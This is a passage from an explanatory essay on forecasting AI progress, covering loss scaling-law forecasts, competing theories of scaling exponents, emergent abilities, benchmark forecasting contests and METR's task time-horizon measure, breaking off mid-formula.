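Developers do not rely on published constants for their own forecasts. They train a series of small models with the methods they plan to use for the large one and fit a curve to those. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the most famous case. The company fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, c is the irreducible loss, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative. None of the smaller models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results, and tested it on the company's own program code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss landed almost exactly on the curve.

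Fermi's group had worked similarly when they tested thirty small piles before building a large one. OpenAI's forecast was easier than most of those discussed so far because it was conditional. OpenAI predicted the loss for an amount of compute it had already decided to use, and did not have to predict when anyone would use that much. But outsiders had to take the result on trust, because OpenAI published the forecast and the outcome together and disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute.

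Marin, an open research project, has since published forecasts before the results came in. According to the model description in FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens used 300 times less compute than the run itself and came within 0.2 percent of the final loss. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that Marin then forecast a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters. The final loss was lower, which was a better result for the developers but still a forecasting error.

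Losses change slowly, so a forecast's percentage error should be judged against the improvement that more compute brings. In the corrected fit, a hundred times more compute lowers the loss by about 4.4 percent, from 1.97 to 1.89. Marin's error of 0.2 percent is about a twentieth of that, so its forecast was very good. *InfoLaw* (2026) presents a formula that also accounts for the quality of the text and how often the model sees it. For models of up to 7 billion parameters, its average error was 0.15 percent and its largest was 0.96 percent. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a formula fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters predicted the losses of models up to 20 times larger with a typical error of about 8 percent. The paper calls this a clean transfer. At Chinchilla's scale, an error of 8 percent would be larger than the whole improvement from a hundredfold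 increase in compute, although losses vary much more among models as small as the paper's.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is less favorable. It says that the promise of predicting large runs from small ones "proved difficult to keep", and cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. The favorable and unfavorable assessments can both be accurate, because a team that tunes every model in a series with the same care can extrapolate well, but someone who borrows another team's exponents often cannot. Successful forecasts probably also get more publicity than failed ones.

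A small mistake in the slope should cause larger errors the further the forecast extends, as in Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows this for losses, where the uncertainty from the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the small runs, and uncertainty about the floor adds to it. A change in the training method or the data mix can also alter the curve itself, as the paper notes, and a margin of error calculated from the old runs does not cover that.

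### Why would loss follow a power law?

None of these forecasters needed to know why the curve has its shape. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review the proposed explanations and conclude that nobody yet knows why loss falls as a power law or what determines the exponents. They propose that the decisive test of an explanation is whether it can predict the exponents from the data and the model's design, without using the curve itself.

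One group of explanations is about the dimension of the data. A picture with a million pixels consists of a million numbers, but real pictures vary in far fewer ways, so they lie close to a surface of much lower dimension d. Suppose a network with N parameters divides this surface into about N patches and treats the function it is learning as linear within each patch. The width of a patch is then proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the width, so the squared error is proportional to N^(−4/d). In ten dimensions, halving the width takes about a thousand times as many patches and cuts the squared error to a sixteenth.

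This argument gives a reason for both the power law and the small exponents. Calculating an exponent from it, however, requires measuring d, which researchers have usually done by examining the internals of networks they had already trained. The argument predicts the form of the law in advance but has not given a reliable exponent for language.

Other researchers explain the law by supposing that a model learns many separate skills, the most useful ones first. Suppose the kth skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+s), where s is positive. A model that has learned the first n skills still makes mistakes on the rest, and their combined frequency is proportional to 1/n^s. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss falls as a power law with exponent s. For s = 0.35, learning ten times as many skills cuts the remaining error by a factor of about 2.2.

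The idea is plausible because word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law. But nobody has a list of the skills that language requires, so researchers choose s to match the curve they have already measured. Dębowski's *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) replaces skills with things people can count. It derives a scaling law from Zipf's law, using the rates at which new words and total information increase as a text grows, but leaves the values of the exponents to a future theory.

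### Exponents from the statistics of text

The most serious attempt to meet the test comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their theory covers models whose only constraint is the amount of training text, and it uses two properties of that text:

- Tokens that are far apart have less to do with each other. The correlation between two tokens n places apart falls as n^(−δ).
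- More context makes the next token easier to predict, with diminishing returns. The uncertainty that remains after n tokens of context, measured above its floor, falls as n^(−γ).

A model can only learn a correlation that stands out from chance coincidences in its training text. In a text of D tokens, those coincidences have a size of about 1/√D. The longest distance at which the model can learn anything is therefore the n for which n^(−δ) equals D^(−1/2), and that is D^(1/(2δ)). Putting this distance into the second property gives

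L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2δ))

The researchers measured γ = 0.325 and δ = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI systems. With these values, ten times as much text lets the model use context about 3.7 times as long, and the predicted exponent is 0.325/1.76, or 0.185. The predicted exponent for a collection of Wikipedia articles is 0.141. The researchers trained models on samples of different sizes from both collections, and the losses fell at rates consistent with these predictions, though they had not adjusted anything to make the slopes agree.

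A forecaster could predict the exponent only after training at least one good model on the text. Counting pairs of tokens is enough to measure δ, but measuring γ takes a trained model, because there are far too many possible contexts to count. For each network design, the researchers measured γ from the losses of the model they had trained on the most text. They did not use the slope they were trying to predict, so the exponent is still a real prediction, and the different designs gave consistent values of γ. The tests were also small. The models used context a few tens of tokens long, while leading systems train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once.

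### Rival accounts

Barkeshli and colleagues directly challenge explanations based on patterns in the data. They generated a random network of about 8,000 points with about 50,000 links, let a walker move through it at random, and trained small models to predict the walker's next position. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law, yet the models' losses fell as power laws with both the number of parameters and the amount of data. Scaling laws also appear outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted one to models of particle collisions and predicted five later runs to within 0.7 percent, the largest with 113 times the compute of any run in the fit.

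The training data still matters. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained models on progressively simpler artificial text, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for the amount of data stayed near 0.5.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue further that the design of the models fixes the exponents. Language models turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. As a model becomes surer of the right token, softmax makes each further correction weaker, and Liu and Gore derive from this that the loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. They also argue that the loss from limited size is inversely proportional to the network's width and to its depth. The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth, so if width and depth grow in step, this loss falls as N^(−1/3). Better data or a better design would change A and B but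 not α or β.

Liu and Gore's exponents fit Hoffmann's data fairly well. The original estimate of β, 0.28, and the corrected one, 0.37, fall on either side of one third. Cagnetta's theory gives 0.14 to 0.19 for its own texts, and Liu and Gore suggest that his theory describes only the early part of training, before the model becomes confident. Their own theory needs no measurement of the data, which would make it the better tool for forecasting. But they proposed it after other people had measured the exponents, and they describe it as a hypothesis that still needs checking.

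*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) points out that too little data, too simple a model and unfinished training can all produce similar curves, so more curves of the same kind may not show which of these is responsible. Researchers will have to vary one cause at a time and see which exponents change.

### Is a theory on its way?

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of how networks learn is taking shape. They call it learning mechanics because they expect it, like physics, to use simple laws for averages over very many parts. Their main reason for optimism is that researchers know a network's design, data and learning rule exactly, and can record every weight at every step of training. They list predicting scaling exponents in advance among the problems they expect the theory to solve within ten years.

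Sceptics doubt that the theory will be of much practical use. They object that it has so far mostly explained regularities that engineers had already found. Its best practical result is a rule for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones, and people can derive much of that rule from toy models. Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in day-to-day network training, but they answer that partial theories already help in places and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop.

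The sceptics are right about the forecasting record. OpenAI and Marin made their forecasts by curve fitting, and no theory of the exponents would have improved them much. But Simon and colleagues also compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which suggests what a theory might add. Astronomers used Kepler's laws to predict the positions of planets for decades before Newton explained the laws. With his theory they could also work out how the planets pull each other off Kepler's paths, and so when Kepler's laws would fail.

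### Where the curve might bend

The most discussed threat to the curve is a shortage of text. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, starts from the fact that training compute is growing much faster than the supply of text on the web. The fitted formula already covers a simple version of this problem. If a developer has only 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term in the corrected fit stays at 0.075, so even an infinitely large model cannot get its error below 1.82 + 0.075, or about 1.89. A model ten times Chinchilla's size, trained on ten times as much text, would do at least as well.

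Developers can also show a model the same text many times, which the formula doesn't cover. Kim and colleagues found that with the usual methods, a model trained this way eventually fits its training text too closely and gets worse at predicting new text. When they raised weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, to 30 times the standard setting, the loss again fell smoothly as the models grew. A forecaster who had seen only the first result would have reported a bend in the trend that was caused by the training method.

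The theories conflict on whether training repeatedly on the same text can keep reducing a model's error. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, a model needs new text to distinguish weak, long-distance correlations from chance, so progress should stall when new text runs out. Liu and Gore think that training steps matter more than new text, and that once the text is varied enough, further passes over it may keep lowering the loss. Forecasts for the 2030s depend on which theory is right, but the fit to past curves is not enough to decide.

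Cagnetta and colleagues name another condition for a bend. Their law should fail when the distance over which a model can learn reaches the longest context it can take in. Developers can postpone this by building models with longer contexts, provided that distant text still contains useful information, which it seems to. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) measured how much one stretch of text helps to predict the next. The amount grew as a power of the length, with exponents between 0.56 and 0.66, and showed no sign of levelling off over a thousandfold range of lengths.

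Changes in training method are harder to foresee. Hoffmann's result was one such change, since developers who followed it got a lower loss from the same compute than they would have by following Kaplan's advice. The improvement came from more experiments, and no theory had predicted it. Liu and Gore predict that new methods will shift the curve without changing its slope. They cite Muon, a recent training algorithm that seems to give a constant gain in speed and leave the slope about the same, but Muon's results were already available when they made this prediction. None of these theories covers the turn to reasoning models in 2024, because they describe how models learn to predict text, not how developers train them further afterwards.

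The closest thing to a predicted break is in 2022 work on image classifiers by Ben Sorscher and colleagues. They calculated that error could fall faster than any power law if researchers kept only the most informative training examples, and then found faster improvement in experiments. Researchers could therefore use the theory to cause a break. However, the group reported the calculation and the experiments together, and worked with systems much smaller than today's language models. Nobody has used any of these theories to predict a break in the loss of a leading language model before it was observed.

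A developer who forecasts loss can run and repeat a series of cheap experiments at will, and knows the inputs exactly because the developer sets them. Only some of the conditions that would break the trend are known, and experiments have revealed more of them than theory has. The forecast also lacks a target level, because nobody knows what loss an AGI would have, or whether loss is the right measure for identifying one.

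## Predicting abilities from a falling error rate

A developer who can forecast a model's loss still doesn't know what the model will be able to do. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case against trend forecasts on this gap. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they accept that a line which has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But people who ask about the future of AI usually want to know what will happen when the line reaches a certain height, and nobody knows which heights matter. Their example is perplexity. A forecaster can extend its curve, but someone has to run a model with a given perplexity to find out how well it plays chess. Nobody knows the perplexity at which an AI system could kill everyone either, and better algorithms may make the graph irrelevant before then.

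For this reason their book gives no date. They think it is hard to predict when somebody will train a model with 10^27 operations and what would follow. They make only a few predictions, which they consider easy, and the book's title states the main one. They can consistently predict an outcome without a date, just as someone who doesn't know the height of the bath's rim can be sure the bath will overflow if it has no drain. But that person has to know that there is no drain, and Yudkowsky and Soares likewise need separate arguments about what a superhuman AI would do, because their point about perplexity only explains why they give no date.

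Average loss is a poor guide to a model's chess ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the test text comes from chess games. If a model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1, a huge improvement, its average loss falls by 0.0001. The best published forecasts of loss have errors of about 0.2 percent, or 0.004 for a loss of 2, which is forty times as large. A forecaster could therefore predict the average loss very accurately and still miss the improvement in chess.

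However, developers can also measure chess skill directly. After training several models, they can plot skill against loss and extend the curve. Nobody can do this for the ability to kill everyone, because observing it once would leave no one alive to collect more data. The argument is therefore much stronger for the dangerous level of ability than for chess, and researchers can test it on ordinary skills.

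### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger models suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric often creates the jump.

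Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get every step right, and its errors are independent. The model's chance of completing the task is then its accuracy on one step raised to the power of ten.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

The left column increases steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model with 50 percent accuracy on each step would most likely solve none, so it would look the same as a much worse model. A forecaster who gave credit for single steps would have seen the improvement coming.

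This reply explains how a smooth trend can produce a sudden jump, but a customer who needs the whole task done still sees the jump. To predict it, the forecaster needs the trend in step accuracy and the number of steps. If a task has twenty steps, 90 percent accuracy on each step gives only 12 percent success if errors are independent. For most real work, nobody knows the number of steps, errors tend to cluster, and a model that notices a mistake can go back and fix it. Changing the metric also doesn't always remove the jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some abilities still appeared abruptly.

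### How often benchmark scores follow from loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho took an earlier study's results on 46 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, and checked whether scores improved smoothly as loss fell. In the best case, a simple transformation of the loss puts the scores on a straight line. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 benchmarks, or 39 percent. On the others, scores got worse as loss fell, rose and then dropped, were too noisy to use, showed no trend, or jumped.

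Whether a trend appeared also depended on experimental details. Two groups tested models on the same question-answering benchmark, CommonsenseQA, and one found a clean trend while the other found scores that rose and fell. Among other differences, the groups gave their models different numbers of answers to choose from. On another benchmark, one group seemed to find no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. So the 39 percent applies to one collection of models and tests, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better techniques might raise it.

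Researchers at Apple got much better results by controlling more of the experiment. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left loss out and predicted scores directly from compute. Their formula is

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers (adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests), C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. If a model scores 50 percent and α is 0.2, ten times the compute divides −ln(Q) by 1.58 and raises the score to about 65 percent. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on school mathematics problems.

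These forecasts are good, with some restrictions. The researchers trained all the models in the same way and on a fixed mixture of data. When fitting the formula, they left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. The method therefore works only after an ability has begun to appear and can't predict when that will happen. At the 3.6x yearly growth in physical compute that Epoch AI measured, a 6.7-fold increase takes about a year and a half, which is roughly the range over which Yudkowsky and Soares already trust straight-line extrapolation.

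Krajewski and colleagues report that OpenAI predicted an average measure of GPT-4's success on a programming test from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, although larger models did not always do better on individual problems.

Comparing models from different developers is harder. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text, then compared this with their ranking on six difficult benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation. They then ran each model on worked solutions and measured, for example, how often the next word was among the model's top guesses. A combination of such measures, chosen using other benchmarks, had a correlation of 0.81. A model that can't yet solve a problem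 may still predict the right steps when given a worked solution, so this approach can detect progress while the benchmark score is still zero. In a separate test, one such measure roughly halved the error of forecasts that extended over an 18-fold increase in compute.

The poor result for loss is consistent with the good ones. *Small-Scale Experiments*, which Lourie wrote with other colleagues, relies on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same perplexity, even if their size and design differ. The six families in Patel's test had different training data and different further training. Loss can therefore guide a developer within one series of models but reveals little about how that series compares with a rival's. Lourie and his colleagues add that even within a series, people often can't predict which abilities a given perplexity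 will bring.

A forecaster might still ask how high the best developers' models will score with a given amount of compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected the scores of about 7,000 models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve meant to have 98 percent of models on or below it at every level of compute. They then tested each curve on models released in the period after the one it was fitted to. On four benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98. In mathematics, new models kept scoring above the curve because developers were learning to get more from the same compute.

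The test was easy, because most of the periods lasted only three months and Zhang and colleagues checked the curve only at levels of compute that earlier models had already used. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the curve.

Outsiders can't do much better at the frontier, because they lack the data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no published training compute for 19 of 27 closed systems, including all the 2026 systems in its sample. A company may be able to forecast its next model's scores quite well, but a government that wants to check the forecast doesn't have the data to put in the formula.

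### A mathematics test that outran its forecasters

In studies like these, researchers already know the outcome when they test the forecast. Contests in which people commit to their predictions beforehand are a harder test, and the best-known one began in August 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of what the best scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Steinhardt's group had built one of the benchmarks, MATH, which consists of competition problems with written answers. The best system at the time solved 6.9 percent of them.

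The forecasters predicted 12.7 percent for June 2022, and the result was 50.3 percent. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that this result was far out in the tail of their distribution. The result for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, was also far out in the tail. They predicted 57 percent, and the best model got about 68. They slightly underestimated progress in understanding video and slightly overestimated progress in recognising images altered to fool the system.

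Steinhardt had expected an even lower score than the forecasters, whose 2021 prediction of just over 50 percent on MATH for 2025 surprised him. AI reached that level in 2022. He also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast the 2026 score, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Google published the 50.3 percent on the day the question closed. If it had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. Nobody could have foreseen the jump by extending the earlier scores, which had hardly moved. Forecasters would have needed to know what Google was working on, or at least to give more weight to the chance that someone would train a large model specifically on mathematics.

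The next year's forecasts went better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. The MATH score reached 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on MMLU, with a median of 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models would give 74.2.

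In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) also checked his reasons, which few forecasters do, and concluded that he had identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH. But he had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data, which raised the score. He also hadn't considered that the next record-holder might use less specialised mathematical text than the last one, which it did. These mistakes pushed the forecast in opposite directions, so it turned out somewhat better than his reasoning.

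### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, also forecast whether an AI system would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records his probability as 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as more than 16 percent.

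On 19 July 2025 an OpenAI researcher announced that one of the company's experimental models had performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google's AI also reached gold, and Christiano accepted that he had lost.

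Yudkowsky and Christiano had agreed in advance how much the result should count. Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so he earned log₂(16/8), or one bit of credit. If no system had won gold, Christiano would have earned only log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. For someone who trusted both forecasters equally, one bit shifts that trust to two-to-one in favor of the forecaster who earned it. Christiano thought even this might be too much, because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

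Neither had much evidence to go on. Christiano wrote that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, since few people had invested in automated proof. Readers who discussed the bet in 2022 considered which kinds of problem a specialised program might solve, such as geometry and inequalities. Progress did come first from a specialised system, Google's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad. But just before the 2025 Olympiad, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, the best general-purpose language models could solve only two of six problems in a similar American contest. OpenAI stated that its winning model did not use a narrow method built for the task.

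The outcome fits Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict and that people should spread their probabilities widely. But that doesn't show he could predict it, because 16 percent is still a low probability.

Christiano had also written that gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40 percent. He had to use judgement to decide how much to raise it, however clear the result was.

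### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a larger contest in 2022. It asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters for probabilities on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and let them argue with each other. By 2025 the answers to 38 were known. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that came true, as listed in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension.

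| Result | Experts (percent) | Superforecasters (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25 | 7.2 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every row. The four results were far from independent, because language models improved faster than expected and that raised all four, so the table is closer to one observation than to four. If the results had been independent, the experts would have given the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which would have been strong evidence that domain knowledge helps forecasters.

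The rest of the contest gives another reason for caution. Experts in climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but they were further off. Their median forecast for the cost of clean hydrogen in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps experts are simply more hopeful about their own fields, which improved their accuracy in AI and reduced it in climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

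Steinhardt's comparison suggests that the AI experts knew about recent results that the superforecasters had missed. In the first round of the Institute's contest, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55 percent, barely above what Google's model had just achieved, while the experts' forecasts already allowed for that result. Knowing the latest papers is useful domain knowledge, but it is not a theory of intelligence. Steinhardt ranks Metaculus and himself first, then the Institute's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. He based this ranking on two benchmarks, and because the Institute's questions had not yet closed, he judged its forecasters by comparing them with Metaculus.

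Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, also did well. Individual forecasters beat neither rule over the 38 questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. This is a good result for extrapolation, although it combines all the topics. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which the Institute says partly explains the rules' success. The no-change rule would have failed completely on MATH after June 2022.

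None of the three clearly won. Domain experts did best on a few AI questions with closely related answers, extrapolation did best on a mixed set, and general forecasting skill gave no advantage over expertise on either. The next questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent. The Institute has since turned to panels that forecast AI progress and how much language models could help people who want to make biological weapons. Epoch AI cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts both greatly underestimated that help.

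### Starting from the task

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't do yet. He thinks extrapolation fails for these tasks because there is no series to extend. He accepts that extrapolation often predicts progress well on tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard. This agrees with the Apple experiments, which needed scores at least five points above chance.

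Erdil gives several examples of people who expected future AI to be a better version of the AI they knew. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, and it didn't include programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or making pictures. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of work exposed to existing systems by the fraction of it worth automating and by the likely saving. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for slightly better chatbots, but the calculation leaves out any task that only later systems will be able to do.

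His alternative begins with the fact that brains do these tasks already. For any mental task that people can do, the following should be enough to build a network that does it:

- the computation in a brain and its lifetime, for which he uses the same 10^15 operations a second and 10^24 in total as Cotra
- as much data as a person takes in while growing up
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which fits in less than 100 megabytes because the genome does, and which evolution found with less than 10^45 operations

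In 2025 developers had the computation and data for most tasks but lacked the algorithm. Erdil estimated that people had already used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations on AI, and expected this total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. He assumed that each power of ten up to 10^45 was equally likely to be the amount needed. Starting from 10^30, developers would cover three of the fifteen remaining powers of ten, which gives a 20 percent chance. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, which left a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thought the true chance should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

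The result doesn't depend much on the starting point, since starting at 10^26 gives 16 percent before halving. An upper limit of 10^41, Cotra's figure for evolution, would give 27 percent. The weak part is the assumption that all powers of ten are equally likely, which reflects ignorance rather than any measurement. The result is also a probability for one distant event, and nobody can check it yet.

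Erdil's method gives a more testable prediction about the order in which AI will master tasks. A task should be easy for AI if it offers plenty of data and quick, inexpensive feedback, because a developer can train a model by trial and error only if each attempt can be checked. A computer can check a numerical answer or run a program in seconds, while the results of a business decision may take years. A task should also be easy if evolution had little time to improve how humans do it. Moravec had recognized that seeing and moving are hard for machines because evolution had a long time to refine these abilities. Science is much more recent, so people are probably not very efficient at it. Erdil therefore expected science to be exposed to automation early, although an influential study of jobs had counted scientific skill as protection against it.

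The Olympiad result four months later fits this order, but it is weak support because models trained to reason had already made large gains in mathematics when he wrote, and he plotted those gains himself. The ordering also gives no dates. Someone using it in 2021 might well have expected AI to do well at mathematics before housework, but could not have learned from it that the MATH score would reach 50 percent in 2022.

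### What a correct score forecast is worth

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results of a survey of 421 people at the start of 2025. The participants were mostly early in their careers and worried about AI. They predicted five benchmark scores for the end of the year, along with changes in risk ratings, revenue and public opinion, so forecasts of scores can be compared directly with forecasts of their consequences. Where the table has two starting values, the second includes o3, an OpenAI model whose scores arrived around the time the survey opened.

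| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
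| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some forecasts of scores were better than the revenue forecast, but a score can't go above 100 percent, which limits how wrong a forecast can look. On Cybench, forecasters expected systems to fail 38 percent of the tasks, and the systems failed 18 percent. The predicted failure rate was too high by a factor of 2.1, a slightly larger error than the factor of 1.9 for revenue. Revenue growth also sped up. Many people expected revenue to double or triple as before, and the starting figure was out of date, but actual growth was about 4.8x. Forecasters might have missed this change even if they had known exactly what each benchmark score meant for customers.

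The risk ratings test the step from scores to consequences more directly. OpenAI used to rate its models from low to critical in several areas, and survey respondents forecast whether the ratings would rise. The median forecasts were on the correct side of 50 percent for computer security and autonomy. For help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, respondents gave only a 30 percent chance that the rating would rise from medium to high, but it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats. They overlooked that a model could also reach the high rating by giving useful help to people with only basic training.

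The forecast that AI would pass the level set by human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, was almost exactly right, but passing that level didn't mean AI could do an AI researcher's job. The test consists of seven tidy problems with quick feedback, and the final score covered only five of them. Real research involves huge programs and many tasks at once.

Forecasting a year of benchmark scores accurately does little to show whose longer-term predictions are right. Half of the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 and the rest expected it later, but the two groups predicted the 2025 results about equally well. Eli Lifland, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, and Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree much more about what benchmarks show than about how fast scores will rise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's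 contest, accuracy on the short-term questions was also unrelated to people's estimates of the risk of human extinction.

Even in hindsight, people may disagree about what happened. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reviews ten qualitative forecasts that its author made in January. One was that AI would not get a paper into a leading mathematics journal that year. By the summer the author thought this forecast had plainly failed, but on a closer look found the case ambiguous. Benchmark designers avoid such disputes by deciding beforehand what counts, often by leaving out the parts of real work that are hard to grade.

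Scores can therefore be forecast better than their practical meaning. The good forecasts were for a year or two ahead and for abilities that systems already had to some degree. Yudkowsky and Soares underestimate how much a developer can predict from a series of its own models. But they are right that nobody has derived a date for AGI or catastrophe from a loss or a test score without also making a large judgement about what the number means. Forecasters who had only the scores were relying on short series of data, and a new method could suddenly change the trend. Those who also followed the inputs, by reading about new models and listing possible improvements, usually did better. Forecasters knew the exact target level when the question was about a score, but had no agreed level for other questions.

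## METR's time horizon and the curves that fit it equally well

Benchmark scores stop at 100 percent, and people who predicted them correctly still disagreed about what they meant. In 2025 METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, introduced a measure that rates a system by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. The measure has no maximum, and it is easier to interpret because most people have some idea of what an hour's or a month's work is. METR's graph of this measure over time has become the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially, and forecasters have built scenarios on it, including AI 2027.

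### How METR arrives at a number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result without human judgment.

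METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the length is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29 percent of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

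Each AI system then tries every task, usually six times. METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

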